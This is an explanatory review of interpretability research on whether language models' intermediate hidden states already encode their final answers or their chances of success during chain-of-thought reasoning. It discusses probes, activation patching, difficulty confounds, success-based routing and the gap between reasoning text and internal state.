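# Whether a language model's early chain-of-thought states already encode its final answer, and how to use them without generating the whole chain

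## What would it mean for a half-finished chain of thought to contain the answer?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a problem, it can answer directly or first write out some steps, which researchers call a chain of thought (CoT). A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained further, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that turn out well), to write long chains before it answers. Long chains take time and cost money, so whether all of the writing is necessary is a practical question as well as a theoretical one. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model in some sense "knows" that it will reach a correct answer before its reasoning is over, and whether its calculation might already be complete by then. Several groups have since looked inside models partway through a chain.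 But "the answer is already there" can mean different things, and an experiment that supports one meaning may have no bearing on another.

### How a model computes, one token at a time

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, word fragments, numbers or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model used repeatedly in this research, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from the input tokens to a prediction.

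Each layer does two things. Its attention part gathers information from the states that the layer below produced, at the current position and at all earlier ones. Its feed-forward part then processes each position separately. Both parts add to the vector and leave the old contents in the sum, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out:

new state = old state + attention update + feed-forward update

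After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

Information in this arrangement moves upward through the layers and forward through the text, never down. If layer 28 of a 32-layer model computes an intermediate result, only layers 29 to 32 can use it, at that position or later ones. But if the model writes the result as a token, the result enters again at the first layer, and all 32 layers can use it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) points out that writing tokens is the only way to return a result to the lower layers. Each written token therefore gives the model another round of computation that can build on earlier results, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) accordingly describes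 the chain as a working memory.

The extra computation is separate from the words, though. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) examines how much of a chain's benefit comes from its readable steps and how much comes from the additional forward passes, which a row of dots would also provide. So the hidden states at some point in a chain could be further along toward the answer than the text is.

### A problem about eggs

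*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school math word problems for testing language models. In one of them, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4, and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she make a day? A model's chain of thought might be 16 − 3 = 13, then 13 − 4 = 9, then 9 × 2 = 18.

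If we stop the model just after it writes 13 and take the hidden state at that token from a middle layer, the state presumably encodes 13, since the model has just written it. It might also encode the answer, 18, because the question supplied every number at the start and two small operations might fit into a single forward pass. Or it might encode only 13 and some record of the remaining steps, which are to subtract 4 and double the result. It might encode only a general sign that the problem is easy, or mostly information about the next word.

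### Five claims that are easy to run together

The least demanding claim is that an observer could use the state to tell that the chain will probably end in a correct answer. The state could support this forecast without encoding the answer, since signs of an easy question, such as small whole numbers and familiar wording, would be enough. To support the claim, a researcher needs many chains labeled right or wrong, a forecast that holds up on new questions, and a comparison with a forecast from the text alone.

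A different claim is that the state predicts the answer itself, 18 rather than 9 or 26. The target is the answer the model will eventually give, even if it is wrong. If the model is about to leave out the muffins and answer 26, the state should predict 26. Chains that go wrong are especially informative because on correct chains, a classifier that tracks the model's answer will agree with one that works out the correct answer from the question.

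One can also claim that the model can state the answer if made to. If it is interrupted after 13 and asked for a number, it gives 18. This is a claim about behaviour, and it needs a comparison with the direct answer, because the model might have produced 18 with no chain at all. Even with that comparison, it is unclear whether the model had the answer before the interruption, because the question is still in its input and it may carry out the two missing steps while it responds.

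The claim that the state causes the answer is stronger. Testing it requires an intervention, because correlations cannot establish causation however many chains they cover. The experimenter changes the state, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether the answer changes as the claim predicts.

Lastly, the state might hold a plan or method that leads to the answer after more computation. For example, "13 so far, take away 4, double" gives 18 only once the remaining steps are carried out. The natural evidence would be a state that helps when the model has room to keep computing but stops helping when it must answer at once. This claim and the causal one can both be true of the same state, and an intervention alone often can't show whether the state led to the answer by holding the number itself or a method for computing it.

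An experimenter could test this by copying a state between two versions of the egg problem. The first version has 22 eggs, so its first step gives 19 and its final answer is 30. The second has 16 eggs but a price of $3, and its answer is 27. The experimenter would take the state at the token 19 in the first run and insert it at the same place in the second. If the second run still ends in 27, it did not depend on that state, or other positions made up for the change. If it ends in 45, which is (19 − 4) × 3, the running total moved across and the second run applied its own remaining steps to it. If it ends in 30, the state may have carried the finished answer, or it may have carried 19 along with the instructions to subtract 4 and double. To exclude the second possibility, the experimenter would have to insert the state so near the top of the layer stack, and allow so few further tokens, that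 the model had no room for two more operations.

### The instruments

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states while leaving the model itself unchanged. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the general procedure. For the present purpose it runs as follows. Take several thousand problems, run the model on each, and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and a comparable point in every chain. Label each state with the property of interest, for instance whether the final answer was correct. Fit the classifier on some of the questions and test it on the rest. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property is a logistic regression:

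p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. The dot product w · h is found by multiplying the matching entries of w and h and adding the results. The function σ converts w · h + b into a probability, so a total of 0 becomes 0.5 and a total of 2 becomes about 0.88. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along it h lies.

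If the property has more than two values, the probe learns one weight vector for each value and turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Decoding answers this way requires a fixed list of possible answers, so multiple-choice questions are a good fit. For example, the egg problem could have the options 9, 18, 26 and 32, where the wrong ones come from forgetting the price (9), the muffins (26) or both subtractions (32). States from the same chain resemble one another, so testing a probe on states from a chain it was trained on can inflate its accuracy. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, avoid this by keeping all the states from each question together in either the training data or the test data.

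A linear probe on one state can fail because the experimenter picked the wrong token. The useful state might be at "13" in one chain and at "$2" in another. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each position. It uses an additional learned vector q to compute a score q · hⱼ for every position j in the text so far. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, aⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q · hᵢ), then classifies the weighted average Σⱼ aⱼhⱼ as a linear probe would. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains such probes on beginnings of chains cut at random lengths, so that a single probe can be used at any point in a chain. Success with an attention probe is harder to interpret, because it shows only that the information is somewhere in the text up to that point, including the question, and not that any particular state holds it.

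Forced answering, which uses no probe, cuts the chain at some step and appends text that closes the reasoning and opens the answer. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues add the marker that ends the thinking section and then the first characters of an answer field, so that the only natural continuation is a letter. They then convert the model's scores for the letters A to D into four probabilities. The inserted tokens add a few forward passes, so forced answering measures what the model can do with the partial chain plus a little more computation. Ending the reasoning mid-thought is also unusual for the model, so a wrong answer may result from the interruption rather than a lack of information.

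Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with a hidden state from another. Mehrafarin and Konstas give the model the same question under two instructions. One asks for step-by-step reasoning, and they save the hidden state at every token of the resulting chain. The other asks for the answer alone. They then replace the state at the last token of the answer-only prompt with a saved state from the same layer, and the layers above compute the output from it. The model always picks its most probable next token, so any change in the output must come from the patch. If the patched run gives the correct answer, they call the saved state "recovering"; otherwise, they call it "failed". In the eggs example, this means patching in the state at "13" and checking whether a run that would otherwise give a wrong number now gives 18. However, the patched run may write more than one token, so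 "recovering" covers both states that contain the answer and states that only help the model reach it.

Steering is less drastic. It adds a chosen direction to the hidden states during generation and leaves the rest of their contents in place. A common way to find the direction is to collect two sets of states that differ in the property of interest, average each set, and subtract:

d = (mean of the states with the property) − (mean of the states without it)

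The experimenter then replaces h with h + αd, where α sets the strength. Because d is a difference of means, whatever the two sets have in common cancels out. The weight vector w of a trained probe may not work as well, because its weights also adjust for noise in the states, as Mehrafarin and Konstas note, so w does not generally point from one average to the other. Adding αd changes a state's length as well as its direction, and too large an α can ruin the model's output.

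### What counts as a good score

Suppose a probe names the model's final answer on 31% of 500 new questions, each with four options. Blind guessing gives 25%, so the probe seems to have found something. But suppose also that the model chooses option B on 28% of these questions. A probe that had learned nothing except to say B every time would score 28%, and this is the null baseline that the result has to beat. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, express the distance from a baseline p₀ over n questions as

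z = (accuracy − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

The probe's z is about 3.1 against a baseline of 25%, just over the threshold of 3 that they set in advance for their own tests. It is about 1.5 against a baseline of 28%, which is weak evidence.

The same problem is worse when predicting success. If a model solves nine problems in ten, a probe that always predicts success is 90% accurate. Many papers therefore report the AUROC (or AUC), the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if three chains that end correctly score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two that end wrongly score 0.5 and 0.2, the correct chain scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A probe that gives every chain the same score has an AUROC of 0.5, whatever the share of chains that end correctly.

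A probe can beat its null baseline and still be weak evidence about the model, since a flexible enough classifier may learn the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for probes that label individual words, for example as nouns or verbs. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word occurs, and train the probe on these labels as well. The probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. By this measure, a probe with 80% accuracy on the real labels and 30% on the random ones is better evidence about the model than a probe with 83% and 70%.

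Control tasks do not carry over neatly to final answers. Belinkov remarks that they suit properties of words and that their use for whole sentences is less clear, and the same difficulty applies to whole questions. A probe can score well on words by memorising their labels, because the same words appear in the training and test data, but questions in a fair test do not recur. If every question receives a random label, no probe of any capacity can do better than chance on new ones. Boppana and colleagues include a random-label probe among their checks, and it is a reasonable guard against leaks between training and test data. It cannot rule out a probe that picks up 16, 3, 4 and 2 from the hidden states and learns its own rough way to get from those numbers to the answer. Other baselines are better at testing for this. Afzal and colleagues train a classifier on BERT, an older and smaller language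 model that receives only the text. Others, in Belinkov's account, train the same probe on a version of the network with random weights. Any accuracy that such a baseline can match is not evidence of progress inside the model.

### Why the model may not use an answer that a probe can find

Researchers train the probe after the model has been trained, and the probe's score does not depend on what the model does next. Belinkov considers this disconnect a main limitation of probing. A probe could very likely tell from the state at "13" that the problem is about ducks, but the answer would still be 18 if the ducks were geese. Similarly, a middle layer could produce an early 18 as a by-product that no later layer uses, and the model could then write 13 − 4 = 9 and get its 18 from the written 9.

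A probe's timing can also make its results misleading. Just before the model writes a token, its hidden state has to carry whatever is needed to produce that token. A probe applied right after "9 × 2 =" should easily find 18, but that would not be evidence of foresight. Han and colleagues raise this problem for chains in which the model considers several candidates in turn. The state before a mention of option B may well indicate B, whether or not the model finally picks it.

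Interventions come closer to showing whether the model uses the information in a state, but removing information and inserting it test different things. Belinkov describes a removal procedure that trains a linear probe, deletes the direction it found from the states, and repeats until a linear probe can recover little of the property. If the model still answers 18 after losing every trace of 18 that a linear probe can detect at that point, then either it did not need what the probe had found or it worked out the number again from the text. Patching inserts information by copying a state into another run. If copying the state at "13" into a direct-answer run makes that run produce 18, then the state was enough to produce the answer there. The original chain also had the written 13 to work from, so it may have reached 18 without relying on the state.

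## Does foreseeing success mean knowing the answer?

Afzal and colleagues used probes rather than interventions, and trained them to predict whether the model would succeed, not what it would answer. They asked two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to reason step by step through math problems from three collections: AQuA (multiple-choice algebra), Cn-k12 (Chinese school exercises in English translation) and Olympiad (contest problems, plus some from forums and summer schools). Llama solved 62% of AQuA, 28% of Cn-k12 and 22% of Olympiad. The researchers selected questions so that half of the chains in each set were correct, so the null baseline was 50%. Each of the six combinations of model and dataset had 10,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions.

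The models always picked their most probable next token, so each model produced one chain and one outcome per question. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini judged whether the outcomes were correct, except for Llama's test chains, which master's students judged by hand. Afzal and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer of the language model. Each probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Its input was the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Probes for layers near the middle of the model usually worked best. The baseline was the text-only BERT classifier.

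Before generation, the probes were right on 60.0 to 76.4% of the test questions and the BERT classifiers on 53.5 to 69.1%. Afzal and colleagues then did the same after each tenth of the chains.

| Accuracy (%) | BERT, before the chain | Probe, before the chain | Probe, halfway | Probe, at the end | BERT, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | 53.5 | 60.0 | 60.1 | 69.4 | 50.6 |
| Llama, Olympiad | 69.1 | 76.4 | 76.5 | 75.9 | 66.9 |
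| Llama, Cn-k12 | 66.2 | 69.1 | 67.2 | 70.9 | 62.4 |
| Mistral, AQuA | 60.1 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 80.2 | 71.8 |
| Mistral, Olympiad | 68.8 | 71.8 | 74.2 | 75.9 | 69.6 |
| Mistral, Cn-k12 | 65.5 | 67.1 | 67.8 | 71.4 | 68.5 |

The result before generation is solid for Olympiad and Cn-k12 but weak for Llama on AQuA. Judging by hand made the test sets unbalanced, and 563 of Llama's 1,000 AQuA chains were correct. Always predicting success would therefore score 56.3%, better than BERT. The probe's 60.0% has a z of about 2.4 against that baseline, below Han and colleagues' threshold of 3. Afzal and colleagues also picked the best of 33 layers by accuracy on the test questions, which inflates the scores somewhat.

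### A forecast that stops improving

The forecast was about as accurate before the chain as after it on Llama's Olympiad and Cn-k12 sets. With 1,000 test questions, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so both of the small changes in the table could be sampling noise. Afzal and colleagues ask whether the model has already finished its calculation in such cases.

The curve is flat at a level too low to fit this reading well. A completed chain contains the answer in plain text, yet the probe is still wrong on about a quarter of the Olympiad questions. If the probe were picking up the answer and comparing it with what the question calls for, the finished chain should improve its accuracy. It didn't, which suggests that the probe relies on something that is present from the start and changes little when the answer appears.

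On Mistral's AQuA chains, by contrast, the probe's accuracy jumps from 67.4% at 90% of the way through to 80.2% at the end, but the text becomes more informative too. In failing chains, Mistral often writes that the options must contain a mistake, and BERT can detect this. BERT does slightly better than the probe from 60% to 90% of the way through.

Generation also stopped at 512 tokens, which complicates the result. Llama's Olympiad chains averaged 402 tokens, so many probably hit the limit. A chain that is cut off has no final answer and presumably counts as a failure. If so, the probe can score well by predicting which solutions will be long. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) shows how much a limit can matter. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of a small model's answers to GSM8K problems counted as correct, while 94.2% of the answers that a program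 could read were correct when the limit was 448.

### From similar states to the same answer

Afzal and colleagues supported the probe results with singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), a similarity measure that Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *SVCCA* for comparing layers and networks. It needs no labels or classifier. To compare states 30% of the way through the chains with states at the end, we would run the same questions through the model and make one table for each point, with a row for each question and a column for each of the 4,096 numbers in a state.

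The singular value decomposition comes first. It finds the directions in which the states in each table vary most, and we keep enough of them to account for, typically, 99% of the variance. Canonical correlation then looks for a weighted sum of the kept directions in one table, and another in the other table, whose values correlate as strongly as possible across the questions. It repeats the search for further pairs that are uncorrelated with those already found. If k is the number of directions in the smaller set and ρᵢ is the correlation of the i-th pair, the score is the average:

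SVCCA similarity = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ) / k

A score of 1 means that the kept part of one table is a linear transformation of the kept part of the other, so the two tables can score highly even when their individual numbers are quite different.

At layer 14 of Llama, early states were more similar to final ones on Olympiad and Cn-k12 than on AQuA. These were also the two datasets on which the probe did no better with later states. Afzal and colleagues take this as a hint that the early states may encode the final answer itself, as well as whether it will be correct. They then tested this idea by telling the model to stop and answer, with poor results.

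The hint is weak because the score is an average over directions. Suppose SVCCA keeps 200 directions, and 190 of them concern the topic, the wording and the sizes of the numbers, and correlate at 0.95 throughout the chain. If the other ten concern the answer and are unrelated to anything in the early states, the score is still 0.90. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows more generally that several popular similarity measures are equivalent to measuring how alike two sets of states are for decoding, averaged over a range of possible targets. That average can be high even if the similarity for one particular target, such as the answer, is low.

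The contrast between datasets could have other causes. AQuA chains usually finish within the limit and end by choosing an option, so their final states come from an unusual point in the chain. If many Olympiad chains stop at the 512-token limit, their "final" states come from the middle of a calculation and could easily resemble earlier states from the same calculation. The comparison also covers only three datasets, one model and one layer.

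### Difficulty as a rival explanation

A steady estimate of the question's difficulty would explain nearly all the results so far. It would be available before generation, stay useful without improving, and make early and late states more alike. Selecting equal numbers of successes and failures does not remove this signal, because the successes will mostly be easier questions. In both models, the probe did best on Olympiad, then Cn-k12, then AQuA, and so did BERT before generation. We would expect the same order if the probe and BERT both relied largely on properties of the question.

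Models encode an estimate of a problem's difficulty. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models and could predict human difficulty ratings of competition problems with a rank correlation of about 0.88. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a linear probe on the last prompt token can sort math problems by difficulty.

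*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) shows most clearly how well a success probe can do by relying on problem difficulty. The sample has 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH, a set of competition problems labelled by difficulty. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. David pooled the last-layer states of the four most recent tokens, compressed them to at most 128 numbers and fitted a logistic regression to predict success. After four tokens of reasoning, its AUROC was 0.84. The best baseline, which combined the length of the text so far with the model's uncertainty about its next token, reached 0.59.

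That baseline contains nothing about the question. The two success rates imply that a predictor using only the label "easy" or "hard" would have an AUROC of about 0.77. The probe's AUROC was 0.77 within the easy problems and 0.72 within the hard ones. The probe therefore has some information beyond that label, though problems still differ in difficulty within each group. The 0.84 figure is a poor measure of how much additional information the probe has.

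David's probe gets worse later in the chain, and the proposed explanation is a selection effect. Easy problems finish early and drop out of the sample, so by 512 tokens only 566 of the 1,500 chains remain, and a disproportionate share are for hard problems. The probe's performance may therefore fall because the remaining problems are harder, even if the states lose no information. Afzal and colleagues avoid this by cutting each chain at percentages of its length, so every chain contributes at every point. But a 10% cut falls at token 20 of a 200-token chain and token 50 of a 500-token one, which gives the probe a clue to the chain's total length.

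David also stopped generation at 512 tokens. Judging by the success rates, about 621 chains failed, and 566 chains reached the limit, so many of the failures may be chains that were cut off before they finished. But David reports that the early AUROC stayed above 0.84 among long chains alone, so length is unlikely to fully explain it.

### Whose difficulty?

Some problems are hard for students but easy for a model, and the model's states reflect at least part of that difference. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used competition problems with a difficulty score derived from students' results and the success rates of several models. Linear probes on states from the end of the prompt recovered the human score with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but the model's own success rate with only 0.40 to 0.64. Even so, a probe trained on the model's successes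 predicted its failures better than the human score did.

These probes mostly beat simple text baselines. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe's average AUROC over three math benchmarks was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier on word frequencies (TF-IDF) and 0.61 for question length. But for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, question length reached 0.73 and the probe only 0.68.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also report that success becomes harder to predict as a model reasons for longer. With GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that has low, medium and high reasoning settings, the average AUROC fell from 0.78 at low to 0.64 at high. Most of that fall comes from AIME 2025, a 30-problem test on which the model made only two errors at the high setting. The AUROC stayed at about 0.85 on the 5,000 test problems of MATH, but fell from 0.79 to 0.69 on nearly 3,000 of the competition problems with student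 scores, so the effect is probably real on some tasks. Perhaps more of the outcome depends on what happens during the chain when the model reasons for longer.

For factual questions, a success signal looks more like familiarity with the subject. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters without asking for step-by-step reasoning. Its probe was the difference between a model's mean state at the end of trivia questions it got right and its mean state at the end of those it got wrong. This direction predicted success with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83 on new trivia questions and 0.73 to 0.88 on naming the country of a city. It failed on GSM8K word problems (0.50 to 0.60) but worked on one-step sums such as 5 plus 2 (0.78 to 0.86). Among the birth-year questions that one model answered correctly, those about Einstein and Darwin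 were among the highest-scoring. Questions to which models replied "I don't know" tended to score lowest.

Predictors of factual success can also exploit shortcuts in the questions, as Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) point out in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a predictor can forecast its success fairly well just by recognising the subject. A question with two possible answers is also easier to get right by luck.

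BERT is a weak control because it is much worse at interpreting mathematical text than the model under study. A stricter control is to predict a model's success from the hidden states of a different model of similar size. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using only states from the end of the question. In math, another model's states predicted success as well as the model's own.

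One could object that all three models might have started on the same calculation. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, where the other model's chances of success are a misleading guide. On these questions, a model's own states had a small advantage when the subject was factual, closing about 5% of the gap between the best rival probe and a perfect score, but still had none in math. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with larger models trained to predict each other's successes.

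This is the strongest evidence against reading a math success probe as a sign of an early answer. It fits with the finding that difficulty for models differs from difficulty for people, because a problem's features may make it hard for language models in general without showing up in students' results. But Ashuach and colleagues did not examine states inside the chain, where a model's own calculation could begin to matter.

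### Holding the question fixed

Kirin's study does examine states inside the chain, and it controls for question difficulty by comparing two answers to the same question. The model was Ouro-RLTT, which runs its layers four times for every token, and the task was to decide whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. Kirin sampled four answers per question and read the states over the first 48 tokens, using only answers that had not stated a conclusion by then.

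Across questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.683. A predictor that used the model's confidence in its tokens and six facts about the question, such as the length of the proof, but no hidden states, reached 0.681. Combining the two gave 0.734, but the interval for the improvement just included zero. Question difficulty could therefore explain most of the probe's forecast. Kirin also compared pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, which difficulty cannot explain because it is the same for both answers.

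The probe's success is still not evidence of an early answer. A word-frequency classifier on the same 48 tokens did just as well (75%), so the signal was also present in the text. In 78% of the pairs in the wider sample, the wrong answer came sooner than the right one. The probe succeeded mostly on those pairs, so it may have been detecting how soon an answer would come. On GSM8K, it ranked 53% of pairs correctly, which is consistent with guessing.

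### A use that needs no answer

A forecast of success can be valuable without any information about the answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues used theirs for routing, which means choosing a model for each question before any model starts to write. Their pool contained two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at its three settings. For each question they chose the option i with the highest value of

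pᵢ − λcᵢ

where pᵢ is the probe's estimate of the chance of success, cᵢ is the average cost scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Success here meant that the most common of five sampled answers was right.

On MATH, always using GPT-OSS-20B at high effort gave 92.0% accuracy for $40.00. The router reached 92.1% for $12.56, which is 69% less, even including the cost of reading the prompt with every model. But always using medium effort gave 91.4% for $11.78, so most of the saving was available without a probe. With λ at zero, the router reached 93.1% for $26.18, a higher accuracy than any single option. A perfect forecaster would have reached 95.7% for $6.44, so better probes could still improve both accuracy and cost substantially. On GSM8K, where the cheaper models were already as good as the expensive ones, routing gained nothing over always using the 7-billion-parameter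 math model.

### Why the inference runs only one way

There is a trivial sense in which the answer is present from the beginning. Because the models of Afzal and colleagues always chose the most probable token, the prompt fixed the whole chain and its answer in advance. Anyone with the prompt, the model and enough time could work the answer out. The interesting question is how much of it a limited reader could extract from the state. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, build on a definition that makes this precise:

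usable information = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

Here Y is the thing to predict and Z is the hidden state. H(Y) is the lowest average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, that a given family of predictors (such as all linear probes or all small neural networks) can achieve without the state, and H(Y | Z) is the lowest it can achieve with it. The difference between the two depends on both the family and Y. A success probe measures this difference when Y is "correct or incorrect", but not when Y is "the final answer".

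We can work out whether the model succeeded from its answer and the right answer, but we can't recover its answer from success alone. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two sets of states contain the same information about a detailed target, they also contain the same information about any coarser target that one can compute from it. So if early and late states contained the same information about both the model's answer and the right one, they would also contain the same information about success. Inferring an early answer from a stable success signal requires the converse, which the theorem doesn't establish.

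A success forecast also carries much less information than an answer. A yes-or-no forecast that is right 76.4% of the time on evenly split outcomes, and errs equally often in both directions, carries about 0.2 bits. Identifying one of five equally likely options takes about 2.3 bits. The hidden state could well hold the additional information, but a success probe gives no evidence that it does.

A forecast of failure is even less informative, because there are different kinds of failure. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) restarted wrong chains from many intermediate points, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Some problems were too hard for the model from the start. In other cases, one step ruined a chain that could have succeeded, and in others a new continuation could still have reached the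 right answer even late in the chain. A probe trained on the label "incorrect", which covers all three kinds, had an AUROC of 0.81 even at the end of the chain, while eleven simple text features gave 0.77 to 0.78.

Predicting whether a chain will succeed differs most clearly from knowing its final answer when the chain fails. In the egg problem, the options are 9, 18, 26 and 32, and the correct answer is 18. Anyone who had solved the problem could infer from a reliable forecast of success that the model will say 18. A reliable forecast of failure would only rule out 18, leaving three possible answers.

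## How early can the answer be read while a reasoning model thinks?

Predicting whether a model will succeed doesn't show which answer it will give, so Boppana and colleagues trained probes to predict the model's final answer, right or wrong. They studied two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and many of its questions need little more than recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics questions, which usually take several steps to answer.

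### Three ways to read an unfinished chain

Boppana and colleagues cut each chain at many points and predicted the final answer letter with attention probes and with forced answering. They also used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a monitor. It received the text up to the cut and output the letter that the text seemed to favour, or "N/A" if there was none.

The researchers instructed the monitor not to solve the question, not to treat mere discussion of an option as support for it, and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. Its accuracy therefore reflects how explicitly the text indicates an answer. A monitor allowed to solve the question could often predict R1's choice on an easy question without seeing any of the chain.

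On MMLU, the probes and forced answering were accurate from the start of the chain, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. The best R1 probe predicted the final letter 88.0% of the time, averaged over all positions in each chain and then over 528 held-out questions. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started much lower and improved together. The probes trained on MMLU averaged 67.8% there for R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS. Some of the drop may come from testing the probes on a dataset they weren't trained on, but forced answering, which needs no training, shows the same pattern.

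For R1, accuracy at the start of the GPQA chains was probably somewhat better than chance, though Boppana and colleagues describe it as close to chance. The probe and forced answering were both wrong on about 40% of the questions at that point, so at least one was right on the other 60%. If each had been right 25% of the time, as expected by chance, together they could have covered at most 50%.

### Why a single hidden state was not enough

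A linear probe that used one token at a time reached only 31.9% on MMLU, barely above the 28.2% reached by an attention probe trained on random labels. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model does not keep a copy of the answer at every token, so a probe has to draw on many positions. The comparison slightly favours the attention probe, because the researchers chose training settings that suited it and reused them for the linear probe, but better settings seem unlikely to close the 56-point gap between the two.

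The tokens useful for predicting the answer may be far back in the chain. Han and colleagues trained an attention reader that covered only the latest 64 tokens, using a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 (trained to imitate R1's chains). A quarter of the way through MMLU-Redux chains, the reader was right 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always choosing the most common letter. On the same model, Boppana and colleagues' best probe, which covers all tokens up to the cut, averaged 64.5% over the whole chain.

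These two figures come from different stretches of the chain and different training sets, but they suggest that much of the early signal lies outside the recent reasoning, perhaps in the question and its options. R1's final answer could be read with above-chance accuracy while the model was still processing the question. Early in a chain, a probe may therefore be partly picking up the answer the model would have given without a chain.

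Han and colleagues also tried a probe that covered the whole text so far, using Qwen3-8B and MMLU questions that were not in the training data. Before the chain had mentioned any option letter, the probe beat a baseline that always guessed the most common letter by 40 percentage points. They tested only positions where the next letter in the text was not the final answer, so the probe was not simply detecting the next word. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct option 11.5% of the time. These averages include late positions, but they are good evidence that the probe detects the model's answer rather than working out the correct one.

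### How far the text lags behind

Boppana and colleagues call a chain performative when the probe or forced answering can name the final answer well before the monitor can. In their own summary they add that the word describes a mismatch between the text and the model's internal state, and does not imply deception. To put a number on it, they fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the course of the chain, take the slope at every 5% of its length, and compare the averages:

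performativity = | mean slope of probe accuracy − mean slope of monitor accuracy |

When position in the chain runs from 0 to 1, the mean slope roughly equals the total rise in accuracy. If the probe's accuracy goes from 0.80 to 0.98 and the monitor's goes from 0.20 to 0.80, the rises are 0.18 and 0.60, and performativity is the difference, 0.42.

| Performativity | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
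|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Two parallel curves score 0 on this measure however far apart they are, so a probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would count as showing no performativity. R1's 0.012 on GPQA means that the probe and the monitor improved at almost the same rate, and only the curves show that they also started fairly close together. The scores also depend on how long the monitor waits before naming a letter, since a longer wait would make it start lower and rise more.

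The contrast between the datasets is clear for R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS, whose GPQA score is more than half its MMLU score.

### Two chains from the same exam

On one MMLU question about what people meant by the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability of over 90% as soon as R1 had processed the prompt. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change.

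Another question gives a Python tuple (an ordered list of values) and asks what "print tuple[0]" outputs in Python 3. This line prints the first value in Python 2 but causes an error in Python 3, where print needs parentheses. The probe predicted B, the Python 2 answer, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 worked through the options. At step 38, R1 considered the differences between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed from B to C.

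Boppana and colleagues present the second chain as genuine reasoning, but it also shows that a confident probe can be wrong. Stopping the model when the probe reached 90% would have given the answer B. A well-calibrated probe should be wrong about one time in ten at that level, so this error doesn't necessarily mean the probe was faulty.
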